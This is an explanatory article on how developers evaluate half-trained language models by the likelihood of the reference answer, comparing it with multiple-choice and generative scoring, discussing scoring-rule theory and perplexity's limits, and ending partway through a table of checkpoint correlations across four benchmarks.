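# Scoring Language Models by the Likelihood of the Right Answer Alone: What It Saves and What It Misses

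## Three ways to test a half-trained model

Reference likelihood scores a language model by the probability the model gives to an answer known to be correct. This reference answer comes from the answer key of a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions. Developers use the score mostly on models still in training. It takes very little compute, and it changes even at a stage when models do no better than guessing on ordinary tests. But the calculation leaves out wrong answers, so a model can score well while giving a wrong answer an even higher probability.

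Testers can also use two other formats. In multiple-choice scoring, the tester computes the likelihood of every listed answer and marks the model right if the reference answer has the highest likelihood. In generative evaluation, the model writes its own answer and a grader marks it.

### How a model gives a string a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, and a rarer one may take two or three. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one, and it outputs nothing else. To get the probability of a longer string, a tester multiplies: the probability of the first token given the question, times that of the second token given the question and the first token, and so on. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so testers add logarithms instead.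 For a question x and an answer y of m tokens:

log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

This is the summed log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better.

The sum takes little compute because a single run of a current model over a text, called a forward pass, yields a next-token prediction at every position at once. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how the lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open testing library, does this. The tester joins question and answer, drops the answer's last token (nothing after it needs predicting), runs the model once without generating any text, and looks up the log-probability of each answer token at the position just before it.

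### Why developers keep testing during training

Training a large model takes weeks. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of fully open models, reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs. Developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and test them to learn what the model can do and how fast that is changing while there is still time to act. If one skill lags, researchers can change the mix of training data, as *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) describes.

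The training loss, which is the model's average negative log-likelihood on the text it trains on, is an alternative that requires no extra testing. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a practical guide from a company that builds open models, gives several reasons for not relying on it alone. Training on Wikipedia produces a lower loss than training on web pages because the next token is easier to predict, but the resulting model is not necessarily more capable. A change that affects only mathematics may not be visible in the average. Models can also keep improving at tasks after the loss has flattened.

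So developers often test on actual questions. The Hugging Face team ran more than 100 trial runs while building one 3-billion-parameter model, and each trial needed tests before anyone could learn from it. Trial runs and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, against 276,480 for the main run. The tests also take time. In one fine-tuning stage of Olmo 3, the developers spent 36 hours trying out four learning rates and then about 12 more evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. According to Liu and colleagues, a conventional generative evaluation of a single 7-billion-parameter checkpoint takes roughly an hour, which is a long wait for developers who want to check often.

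### One question, three formats

*From Understanding to Generation* (Hangya, Küch and Gold, 2025) uses the same benchmark material in all three formats. One question, from the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, is "Which was the first European country to abolish capital punishment?" The reference answer is Norway, which is open to dispute because San Marino abolished the death penalty in 1865, decades earlier. Any error in the reference answer affects all three formats. TriviaQA supplies no wrong answers, so Hangya and colleagues had a larger language model propose some, known as distractors. For this question, they were Germany, Italy and Poland.

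Suppose a half-trained checkpoint gives the four answers these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Answer | Probability | Natural logarithm | Length in bytes | Logarithm per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway (reference) | 0.04 | −3.22 | 6 | −0.54 |
| Germany | 0.03 | −3.51 | 7 | −0.50 |
| Italy | 0.09 | −2.41 | 5 | −0.48 |
| Poland | 0.01 | −4.61 | 6 | −0.77 |

Reference likelihood needs only the top row. The tester appends "Norway" to the question and runs the model once. If the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits the word into "Nor" and "way", the model might give the first piece a probability of 0.05 and the second, given the first, 0.8. The product is 0.04, and its logarithm, −3.22, is the score. The answer isn't marked right or wrong. The same forward pass also computes a probability for every other token in the vocabulary at each position,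 but the score ignores these. If "Italy" is a single token, its probability of 0.09 is among those ignored. Testing software offers this kind of scoring as a standard option. UK AISI's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's tool Inspect, describes a scorer that uses only the answer's tokens, such as "Paris" at the end of "The capital of France is Paris".

Multiple-choice scoring fills in the whole table and picks the largest entry. Here that is Italy, so the checkpoint scores zero on this question. Averaging the zeros and ones over a benchmark gives a percentage, and with four options a model that guesses lands near 25%. This format keeps the order of the answers but discards the distances between their probabilities, so Norway would earn the same zero at 0.089 as at 0.0001. It also ignores answers off the list, although the four options here hold only 17% of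 the probability in total. A change in reference likelihood can come from a change in that total or in how it is divided among the options.

Length complicates the comparison between options. Every extra token adds another negative number to the sum, so raw log-likelihood tends to favour short answers. The usual repair is to divide:

length-normalised score = log P(y | x) ÷ length of y

Length can mean tokens, characters or bytes. The choice matters even in the small table above, where Norway scores higher than Germany on raw likelihood but lower per byte. Biderman and colleagues list another option, which subtracts the answer's log-likelihood without the question, log P(y | x) − log P(y). This measures how much the question raised the answer's probability, so a model doesn't get credit merely because "Italy" is a common word.

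Testers must also decide whether the model sees the options. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, distinguish two methods. In answer-text scoring, the prompt holds only the question, and the tester scores the text of each answer, such as "Norway" or "Germany". In option-letter scoring, the prompt lists the options under A to D, and the tester scores the letter. Models early in training do poorly with option letters, so the Hugging Face team uses answer text for small trial runs and starts using letters during the main run. The two methods can give very different results. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 40.2% for Falcon-7B with answer text and 25.9%, about chance, with letters. Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with answer text and 72.4% with letters. A checkpoint's multiple-choice accuracy is close to useless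 without the prompt style.

Generative evaluation gives the model only the question. The model outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one token (the most probable, in greedy decoding), appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until a stop marker appears. With the invented checkpoint, the first token might well be "The", and the full answer might be "The first country was Portugal", which isn't on any answer list.

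A person or program then has to grade that sentence. The same answer can be worded many ways, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two wordings are equivalent are the models being tested, which Biderman and colleagues call the Key Problem. Simple string matching takes little compute but can fail when the wording changes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) advocates having a second language model compare the response with the reference answer. With any of these graders, the result is again only right or wrong, without the probabilities, so a checkpoint that had Norway as a close second choice gets the same zero as one that produced gibberish.

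Half-trained models also fail this test because they have not yet learned to respond in a question-and-answer format, which has little to do with knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives this as the reason that likelihood scoring is more common before those stages and exact matching of generated text is more common after them.

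The single pass that computes the reference answer's likelihood also shows whether greedy decoding would have produced that answer word for word. Biderman and colleagues check whether each answer token was the most probable one at its position. This test is strict, since a model fails if it would have put "The" before the reference answer.

### Bits per byte

Summed log-likelihoods from different questions do not average well, since a few long answers can swamp the rest. Published work therefore usually reports reference likelihood as bits per byte. With B for the length of the reference answer in bytes:

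bits per byte = −log₂ P(y | x) ÷ B = −ln P(y | x) ÷ (B × ln 2)

Lower scores are better. If the model gives "Norway" a probability of 0.04, the loss is 4.64 bits over six bytes, or about 0.77 bits per byte. Some software counts the space before the word as a seventh byte. The unit comes from data compression and is the average number of bits per byte that an ideal compressor built on the model would need to store the answer. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) gives the version in OLMES, a common evaluation standard, which computes the same quantity by dividing the average loss per token by ln 2 and multiplying by the ratio of tokens to bytes. Biderman and colleagues give two versions of the formula, and the first has an extra minus sign that would make every score negative.

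Bits per byte is useful for monitoring training because it can show progress that multiple-choice scoring misses. Suppose the probability of the right answer, Norway, rises from 0.0004 to 0.004 while Italy stays at 0.09. The multiple-choice score is zero both times, but bits per byte falls from 1.88 to 1.33. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports its results on 19 tasks in bits per byte because models of the size it studies often score near chance on multiple-choice questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of how reliably benchmarks separate models, found the measure most useful on hard tasks at small scale.

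Schaeffer and Koyejo show that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although many authors call it independent because the byte count belongs to the text. They took untrained models that give every token equal probability and varied only the vocabulary size. On the letter version of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, accuracy stayed at 22.95% while bits per byte ranged from 4.34 to 10.00. This doesn't matter for a curve of checkpoints from a single run, where the tokenizer never changes, but it is a real problem for anyone comparing that curve with a model from another developer.

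### What each format costs

Hangya and colleagues measure compute in forward passes. Reference likelihood takes one pass per question, multiple-choice scoring takes K passes for K answers, and generative evaluation takes T passes for T generated tokens, where T is normally much larger than K. The Norway question needs one pass for reference likelihood, four for multiple choice, and one for each token the model writes in generative evaluation. A trivia answer may be only a few tokens long, but the limit for the programming tasks in the same study was 2,048. Generative passes also have to run in sequence, since each one needs the token chosen in the one before, whereas the multiple-choice passes can run in parallel.

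K passes is a worst case, and often a misleading one. All four passes on the Norway question begin with the same text, and the model's internal results for a piece of text depend only on that text and what comes before it. Software can store these results (the store is known as a KV cache) and reuse them for every answer. *Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding* (2026), a paper on classifying live audio, gives the arithmetic for questions that share a beginning, and it carries over to answers that share a question. If C(n) is the cost of processing n tokens, P the length of the shared part and Lⱼ the length of the j-th ending, the total is roughly

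C(P) + C(L₁) + … + C(L_K)

in place of K full passes over beginning and ending together.

If a prompt has 600 tokens, which is plausible if it contains a few worked examples, and each answer has two, reference likelihood processes 602 tokens. Scoring four answers in separate passes processes 2,408. Storing the shared part reduces that to 608, about 1% more than for one answer. Sharing saves proportionally less as the answers get longer. With a 100-token question and 200-token worked solutions, scoring one answer processes 300 tokens, while scoring it along with three distractors processes 900, three times as many, even with sharing.

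Reusing a stored prompt barely changes the resulting probabilities. Bukhari, Khalid and Aamir (2026), in *System X*, scored 40 options on copies of one stored prompt and matched the probabilities from full rescoring to within about one part in a million. *SGLang* (2023), which describes a system for running language models efficiently, applied the same idea to the multiple-choice benchmark HellaSwag, storing both the worked examples and each question's text. The saving depends on the software. According to *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture* (2026), the popular engine vLLM recognises shared text only in whole blocks of 16 tokens, while SGLang matches token by token, so a very short question may benefit less on vLLM. Single-token distractors, such as option letters, need no extra pass, as Biderman and colleagues point out, because their probabilities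 already appear in the output of any other pass on the question.

Reference likelihood therefore saves less computation than "one against K" suggests, at least for short answers, but it also saves preparation. Most generative benchmarks list only correct answers, so someone has to make the wrong ones. Hangya and colleagues first tried borrowing answers from other questions, which produced "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6" for the Norway question, and then used a 70-billion-parameter model to generate plausible ones. A developer has to do this only once per benchmark, but reference likelihood avoids it entirely.

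Hangya and colleagues write that scoring only the reference answer takes the least compute of the three methods, but that the saving comes "at the expense of evaluation depth", because it leaves out wrong answers that are highly probable. In the invented table, Norway's score is 0.04 whether Italy's is 0.09 or 0.009. They present both lower-compute formats as aids for use during training and advise against giving up generative tests altogether. Their own correlations between the formats support this advice.

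### Four conclusions a monitor may want

Whether the lost depth matters depends on what the developer wants to conclude. The relevant idea is validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion drawn from it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores entitle researchers to infer, treats validity as a property of the interpretation or use, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane. On this account nobody can certify a score as valid in general. A tester states the intended inference, spells out the conditions under which it would hold, and gathers evidence on those conditions, and broader inferences need stronger conditions. Someone watching a training run may want any of four conclusions, and each needs its own case:

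- The model is still learning. This requires that the score keep moving as long as the model improves at the material, and that it not move for unrelated reasons, such as the model getting used to the format of the answers.
- Checkpoint A beats checkpoint B. Here the score has to put the two in the same order as the test the developer really cares about, and the difference has to exceed the noise. A steadily improving score does not guarantee this. The organisers of a 2025 contest on early testing, TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC early stage evaluation for LLM training competition*, asked entrants for steady improvement early in training and also for rankings that still held at its end.
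- Accuracy is now x. Reference likelihood is not on an accuracy scale, so this conclusion needs a conversion from bits per byte to percent correct. The conversion has to come from other data, and it has to go on working for checkpoints and models outside those data.
- A threshold has been crossed, for instance that the model now solves half of a set of problems. A smooth curve of likelihoods contains no such line. The developer needs the same conversion, with an error smaller than the distance between the estimate and the line, and needs it exactly where a mistake would trigger a decision or fail to trigger one.

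## What the probability of one answer can prove

Reference likelihood can rise between two checkpoints because the model has become better at telling the right answer from wrong ones, or only because it has become more likely to produce something that resembles an answer. A short identity separates the two effects.

### Share and mass

Take a question with K listed answers. Let p be the probability of the reference answer, and let M be the total answer mass, which is the summed probability of all K answers, right and wrong. The answer share is s = p ÷ M. It follows that p = s × M, and taking logarithms gives

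log p = log s + log M

The log of the reference probability p equals the log of the answer share s plus the log of the total answer mass M. This identity holds for any model and any list of answers. Adding a distractor to the list raises M and lowers s by the same factor, leaving p unchanged.

Suppose a question has one distractor, and two checkpoints give these (invented) probabilities:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change in natural logarithm |
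|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.02 | 0.20 | +2.30 |
| Distractor | 0.01 | 0.30 | +3.40 |
| Total answer mass | 0.03 | 0.50 | +2.81 |
| Answer share | 0.67 | 0.40 | −0.51 |
| Choice | right | wrong | |

Reference likelihood uses only the top row, where the log-likelihood improves from −3.91 to −1.61. This gain of 2.30 combines a gain of 2.81 in mass with a loss of 0.51 in share. The model has become ten times as likely to give the right answer but thirty times as likely to give the wrong one, so it now chooses the wrong answer instead of the right one. Read from right to left, the table shows the opposite error, in which the score falls even though the model's choice improves.

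A half-trained model could plausibly learn that a question about a European country is usually followed by the name of one, which would raise the probabilities of Norway, Italy and Poland together. This is real learning, and a model with a total answer mass of 0.03 would fail most generative tests for lack of it. But a model could learn this without learning which country abolished capital punishment.

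### What one half settles

If the reference answer's probability p is more than one half, p alone is enough to show that the answer is more probable than any wrong one, because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one. The reference answer therefore ranks first against any possible list of distractors. Greedy decoding will also produce it, because a product of token probabilities can exceed one half only if every factor does, which makes each token the most probable one at its position.

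When the reference answer's probability p is below one half, p alone can't show whether the model ranks that answer above every distractor. At p = 0.49, a distractor could have probability 0.50 and rank first. Even at p = 0.0001, the reference answer would rank first if every distractor had 0.00001. In general, the remaining probability, 1 − p, is larger than p, so a distractor that held all of it would rank first. If that probability were instead spread thinly enough over unlisted strings, the reference answer would rank first.

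A tester who also scores the distractors can use the answer share. The K shares add up to one, so their average is 1/K. If the reference answer's share is below that average, some other answer's share must be above it, and the model chooses wrongly. A share above one half guarantees a right choice, because the other shares total less than one half. Between 1/K and one half, the model could be right or wrong. With four options and a share of 0.40, the distractors might have 0.20 each, which makes the model right, or one of them might have the whole 0.60, which makes it wrong. With only two options, 1/K is one half, so this uncertain range disappears, and the share of 0.40 in the table was enough to show an error.

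These bounds apply to raw probabilities and can fail after length normalisation. A six-byte reference answer with a probability of 0.6 has a log-likelihood of −0.085 per byte. A thirty-byte distractor with a probability of 0.3 has −0.040, so it ranks higher after normalisation although it is half as probable. When scores are in bits per byte, the threshold for the guarantee depends on the answer's length. A probability of one half corresponds to one bit, so an answer of B bytes has to score below 1 ÷ B. The threshold is 0.17 bits per byte for "Norway" and 0.003 for a 300-byte worked solution.

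### Averaging over a benchmark

Averaging logarithms over many questions adds a further problem. Suppose one model gives the reference answers to four questions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, and another gives 0.3 to all four. The average log-likelihoods are −1.81 and −1.20, so the second model looks clearly better. Yet the first model is certain to get three of the four right, since 0.9 is above one half. The second may get none right, if each question has a distractor at 0.4. (It may also get all four.)

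The fourth question causes the whole reversal. The first model would come out ahead if it gave the right answer to that question a probability above 0.011. Raising that probability from 0.001 to 0.01 would improve the average by 0.58, which would look like progress on a training chart even though the model's answer would probably still be wrong.

An average can still prove something if it is good enough. A question on which the reference answer has a probability of one half or less costs at least one bit, and no question costs less than zero. The average cost in bits is therefore at least as large as the fraction of such questions, which gives

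accuracy ≥ 1 − average bits per answer

An average of 0.2 bits per answer guarantees that at least 80% of answers are correct. An average of one bit or more guarantees no minimum accuracy, and the two models in the example average 2.6 and 1.7 bits. A high average doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy either, because a model can choose correctly on every question while giving each right answer a very small probability. The score therefore guarantees accuracy only once the model is already confident about most of the benchmark, whereas developers value it mostly for its use early in training.

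### When wrong answers need no scoring

In one setting a tester loses nothing by ignoring wrong answers. Suppose the software draws each token at random according to the model's own probabilities. Engineers call this sampling at temperature 1, since the temperature setting, which can sharpen or flatten the probabilities, leaves them alone at that value. Suppose also that the grader accepts exactly one string. The chance that the model writes that string and then stops is P(y | x), with the stop marker counted as part of y. Over N questions,

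expected accuracy = (P(y₁ | x₁) + … + P(y_N | x_N)) ÷ N

The mean probability of the reference answer is the expected accuracy. If a model gives the reference answer a probability of 20%, it doesn't matter whether the other 80% is all on Italy or spread over a million strings, because the grader would mark every one of them wrong.

This is the best argument for the score, and it changes how the worked example looks. When the model samples its answers, its accuracy there improved from one in fifty to one in five, and its chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts rose from 18% to 89%. Only the model's first choice got worse. Reference likelihood is also much more precise than sampling. One forward pass gives the exact probability of the right answer, while estimating an accuracy of 2% on one question with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 784 sampled answers.

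In practice, developers rarely work in this setting. One reason is that they average logarithms. Converting that average back gives the geometric mean of the probabilities, which is never above the ordinary mean. It is therefore only a lower bound on expected accuracy, and it can rank models differently. The two models above have expected accuracies of 67.5% and 30%, but geometric means of 16% and 30%. A developer can avoid this problem by averaging the probabilities themselves, which takes no extra computation. However, the ordinary average is less sensitive to changes in small probabilities. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 barely moves it, and early in training such rises may be the only visible change.

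The equality fails under greedy decoding. If the right answer has probability 0.20 and a wrong one has 0.30, a model whose answers are single tokens will never give the right answer, so its accuracy on that question is zero. Intermediate temperatures have a milder version of the same effect. With two possible answers, the reference at 0.4 and a distractor at 0.6, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which leaves the reference answer with 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36), or 31%. Because the rescaling involves the distractor's probability, accuracy at any temperature other than 1 also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

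The assumption of a single correct string is false for most questions people ask. If a grader accepts both "Norway" and "It was Norway", expected accuracy is the sum of their probabilities, and the probability of "Norway" alone is again only a lower bound. The probability of "Norway" can fall while the sum rises, because probability can shift from one wording to the other.

Reasoning causes a larger mismatch. A model that writes out its working, r, before it answers gives the right answer with probability

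Σ P(r | x) × P(y | x, r)

where the sum runs over every piece of working the model might write. Reference likelihood computed straight after the question measures the probability of the answer with no working at all. A model might give 408 a probability of 0.05 immediately after "What is 17 × 24?" and 0.9 after two lines of multiplication. Scoring a model solution from a textbook does not repair this, since that solution is one term in an enormous sum.

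### Why forecasters ignore what did not happen

Long before anyone applied the question to language models, statisticians debated whether a score should ignore the outcomes that did not occur. A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probabilistic forecast once the outcome is known. *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces* (Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry, 2012) describes this as a game in which a forecaster announces a probability for every possible outcome, one outcome occurs, and the rule assigns the forecaster a loss. A rule is proper if announcing honest beliefs minimizes the forecaster's expected loss, and strictly proper if any other announcement gives a larger expected loss. A rule is local, in the traditional sense, if the loss depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

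With more than two outcomes, only one family of rules is both proper and local:

loss = a(x) − λ ln p(x), with λ > 0

Here p(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome x that occurred, and a(x) is a constant the forecaster can't influence. When a(x) is zero, this is the logarithmic score, and reference likelihood is the same formula with the reference answer as the outcome. Dawid and colleagues credit the result to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), a paper on choosing experiments by the information they are expected to yield. McCutcheon traces it further back, to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), and proves it in a few lines in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*.

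Suppose the loss is some smooth function f of the probability given to the actual outcome. With three outcomes whose true probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃, a forecaster who announces q₁, q₂ and q₃ expects a loss of

p₁ f(q₁) + p₂ f(q₂) + p₃ f(q₃)

The three announced numbers must add up to one, so raising q₁ slightly means lowering another, say q₃, by the same amount. If reporting the true probabilities is optimal, this change can't improve the expected score when q equals p, so p₁ f′(p₁) = p₃ f′(p₃). This must hold for every set of true probabilities, so x f′(x) must be constant. Therefore f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. The argument fails with two outcomes because the probability of one determines the probability of the other, which makes every rule effectively local.

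Bernardo defended locality by arguing that when we judge a scientist's final conclusions, only the probability placed close to the true value should count. McCutcheon supports this with an example in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7, but they disagree about the die. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. The quadratic rule (also called the Brier score), which adds up the squared errors over all outcomes, still rates Amy less accurate than Beatrice because of her opinion about the die.

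*Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) makes a similar point about exams in which students assign a probability to each option. Under a non-local rule, a student can give the right answer a higher probability than a classmate does and still get a lower score, which students would probably find unfair. Suppose the first student gives the right answer 0.40 and one wrong answer 0.60, while the classmate gives the right answer 0.35 and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. The logarithmic rule gives the first student the better score, but the quadratic rule, in the form Bickel uses, where higher is better, gives the first student 0.28 and the classmate 0.44.

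For a developer who cares about which answer the model chooses, though, the quadratic rule ranks this pair correctly, because the classmate's most probable answer is right and the first student's is wrong. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the right answer, which makes it fair to students but means a developer can't tell from it when a wrong answer has a higher probability than the right one.

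This seldom changed the ranking in Bickel's data. Over five years, 1,030 Stanford students took a 15-question exam with four options per question, and the rank correlation between their total logarithmic and quadratic scores was 0.991. The correlation was lower in an older experiment by Staël von Holstein, in which 72 people forecast stock prices, ranging from 0.768 to 0.938 depending on the session.

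The exam figures are a poor guide to half-trained models, however. The students' probabilities for the four options always added up to one, but the total probability a model gives the answer options can rise from 0.03 to 0.50 during training.

The logarithmic score also has the practical advantage of requiring far fewer probabilities than the quadratic score. McCutcheon considers a knockout tournament with 64 competitors, which can unfold in 2⁶³ ways. The quadratic score requires a probability for every one of them. The logarithmic score requires only the probability of each actual result given the results before it, and is the sum of those 63 logarithms. Testers compute the same sum for a reference answer, with tokens in place of matches. A quadratic score over whole answers would require the probability of every string the model could write.

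Locality also has critics. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write that Bernardo's argument "seems subject to debate" and point to atmospheric scientists who want a forecast to get credit for being close. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) defends locality but concedes that it does not by itself show which kind of rule to prefer.

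Other objections concern the logarithm, which puts no upper limit on the loss. The economist Reinhard Selten complained in 1998 that it reacts too strongly to differences between very small probabilities, which are hard to judge. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) repeats the criticism for language models. McCutcheon replies that even a one-in-a-trillion outcome adds only about 40 bits to the loss, and that a forecaster who all but ruled out what happened deserves the penalty. On a 100-question benchmark, however, 40 bits on one question raises the average loss by 0.4 bits, as much as lowering every reference probability from 1 to 0.76. McCutcheon also assumes that the outcome really happened. If the answer key is wrong, as it arguably is for Norway, a model that knows about San Marino is penalized for being right.

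Replacing the logarithm with the plain probability limits the loss but makes the score improper. A forecaster who believes two outcomes have chances of 60% and 40% expects a score of 0.52 from reporting those numbers and 0.60 from reporting certainty in the first. Brehmer and Gneiting show that for two outcomes the best report under this rule is always 0 or 1, and that correcting the rule to make it proper turns it into the ordinary error rate. The sampling identity explains why, since a model that samples its answers would get more of them right if it always gave its most probable answer. A developer who selects checkpoints by mean reference probability will therefore tend to favour overconfident ones.

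Later work relaxed the definition of locality. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) treats continuous quantities and lets the score depend on the slope and higher derivatives of the forecast at the outcome. For discrete outcomes, Dawid and colleagues let it depend on a chosen set of neighbours. Many of the resulting rules use only the relative probabilities within that set, so they work even when the probabilities are known only up to a common factor. If the neighbours are the listed answers, the logarithm of the answer share is a rule of this kind. It does not depend on total answer mass, the other part of the identity, whereas the logarithmic score can't be computed without knowing the common factor.

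### Long answers and diluted errors

A proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but when two models are both flawed, the one with the better score is not necessarily right more often. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) examines this limitation for perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a single reference answer, perplexity measures the reference likelihood, normalised by length in tokens.

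Their theorem concerns a copying task. The model reads a string of zeros and ones, then a stop symbol, and has to reproduce the string. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a decoder-only Transformer, the standard design for language models, with position embeddings that meet a technical condition called compactness. Most schemes in common use meet it.
- The model decodes greedily, and numerical safeguards keep every log-probability above some fixed floor.
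- There is an infinite string whose every beginning the model copies correctly, always giving the right bit a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed amount.

Under these conditions, for every sufficiently large length, the model copies some other string wrongly, with a perplexity arbitrarily close to that of the correctly copied string. If the model copies the original string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the failed copies approaches zero, a perfect score.

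The proof relies on a continuity result by Pasten and colleagues from 2025. If two inputs have the same length and the same last symbol, and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities are nearly the same for both. Flipping one bit of a very long string therefore barely changes the probabilities, and the model still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place. That error adds a bounded loss, which averaging divides by the string's length.

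Suppose a model gives each correct bit a probability of 0.99 over 1,000 bits, for a log-perplexity of 0.010. If it gives one of those bits 0.01 instead, the copy is wrong, but the log-perplexity rises only to 0.015, because dividing by length dilutes the error. The summed log-likelihood, which has no such dilution, falls from −10.1 to −14.6. The theorem does not conflict with the guarantee above one half, since a string with a wrong greedy token always has a total probability of one half or less.

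Veličković and colleagues compute each bit's probability after the bits the model itself has produced, whereas reference likelihood uses the bits of the reference answer. This difference disappears if only the last bit is flipped, because the bits before it are identical. Their experiments use that case, comparing a string of 0s with a string of 0s that ends in a 1. They tested a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose model from Google. In both, the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply as the strings grew longer, and the two perplexities converged. The Gemma results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

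This matters little for a two-token trivia answer. In a long solution or program, though, one wrong digit can ruin the answer while barely changing its bits per byte. The theorem proves that such cases exist but not how common they are on any benchmark.

### Confidence against accuracy

Veličković and colleagues also find a problem that has nothing to do with length. They consider questions with two possible answers and a model that always gives its preferred answer the same probability, 1 − γ. If its accuracy is a, then

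log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

When a question has only two possible answers, the probability of the right one shows whether the model chose it. Any misranking of models therefore comes from averaging logarithms rather than from an unseen wrong answer. The paper plots curves of equal perplexity, which show how accurate a more confident model must be to match the perplexity of a less confident one.

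A model that is right half the time and has a confidence of 60% has a log-perplexity of 0.714. By the formula, a model with a confidence of 90% needs an accuracy of about 72% to match it. If its accuracy is 70%, it scores 0.765, which is worse, so a developer choosing by perplexity would keep the first model even though it is right less often. The required accuracy approaches 100% as the second model's confidence approaches 100%.

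Log-perplexity can also improve when accuracy falls. A model with 90% accuracy and 60% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.551. If accuracy falls to 80% while confidence rises to 80%, log-perplexity improves to 0.500. According to the paper's abstract, perplexity will select a more confident model only if its accuracy has risen commensurately. That is too strong, since the paper's own curves include regions where perplexity improves as confidence rises and accuracy falls.

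Veličković and colleagues tested whether this happens in training by following a small Transformer as it learned parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, log-perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, close to the ideal of −1. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with worse perplexity tended to be more accurate. The most accurate checkpoint on these long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

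This result comes from one small model on a task that the researchers picked because Transformers are known to struggle with longer versions of it, so the reversal is weak evidence of how often ordinary benchmarks misrank checkpoints. The correlation of −0.94 should also be treated with some caution, because both measures improve over the course of training. That shared trend can produce a strong correlation even if the score often puts neighbouring checkpoints in the wrong order.

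## Following checkpoints through training

The share and mass identity shows that reference likelihood can rise while a model's choices get worse, and fall while they improve. Only experiments can show how often this happens in training runs. Hangya and colleagues took checkpoints from eight models, scored them in all three formats, and measured how closely the two scores that take less compute tracked the generative score.

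### Eight models and four benchmarks

The eight models are open base models, which have not been tuned to follow instructions, and their developers published checkpoints from the middle of training. Three are Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and three are OLMo models, one with 1 billion and two with 7 billion. The other two, Amber and Crystal, have 7 billion each, and Crystal specialises in code. The checkpoints come from similar points in each run, between 20 billion and 4 trillion training tokens. Only one model was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the Pythia models stopped at 300 billion, so the number of checkpoints per model varies from five to nine, with 55 in total.

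All four benchmarks normally require the model to write its answer, so the team had to find distractors for each:

- TriviaQA tests factual knowledge. The team tried both the plausible distractors from a larger model and the random ones borrowed from other questions.
- GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and its reference answers include the working. A plausible distractor contains a mistake, such as 48 + 20 = 68 where the correct line is 48 + 24 = 72. Random distractors are solutions to other problems.
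- SQuAD 2.0 asks about passages from Wikipedia. The distractors are answers to other questions about the same passage. They already fit the subject, so the team made no separate plausible set.
- HumanEval asks for short programs, in this case in six programming languages. The plausible distractor is a copy of the correct program with a bug in it, which leaves two options instead of four.

The team reports three correlations between each low-compute score and the generative score. For the within-run correlation, the team calculated a correlation over each model's checkpoints and averaged the results over models, so it most closely matches watching a single training run. The pooled correlation uses the checkpoints of all models together. For the ranking correlation, the team averaged each model's scores over its checkpoints and compared the order of the models in the two formats. A value of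 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that one score goes up exactly as the other goes down.

### How well the cheap scores followed generation

| Benchmark | Within-run: multiple choice | Within-run: reference likelihood | Pooled: multiple choice | Pooled: reference likelihood | Ranking: multiple choice | Ranking: reference likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | −0.58 | 0.93 | −0.17 | 0.90 | −0.90 |
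| SQuAD | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval | 0.86 | −0.19 | 0.77 | −0.03 | 0.70 | −0.43 |
| GSM8K | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

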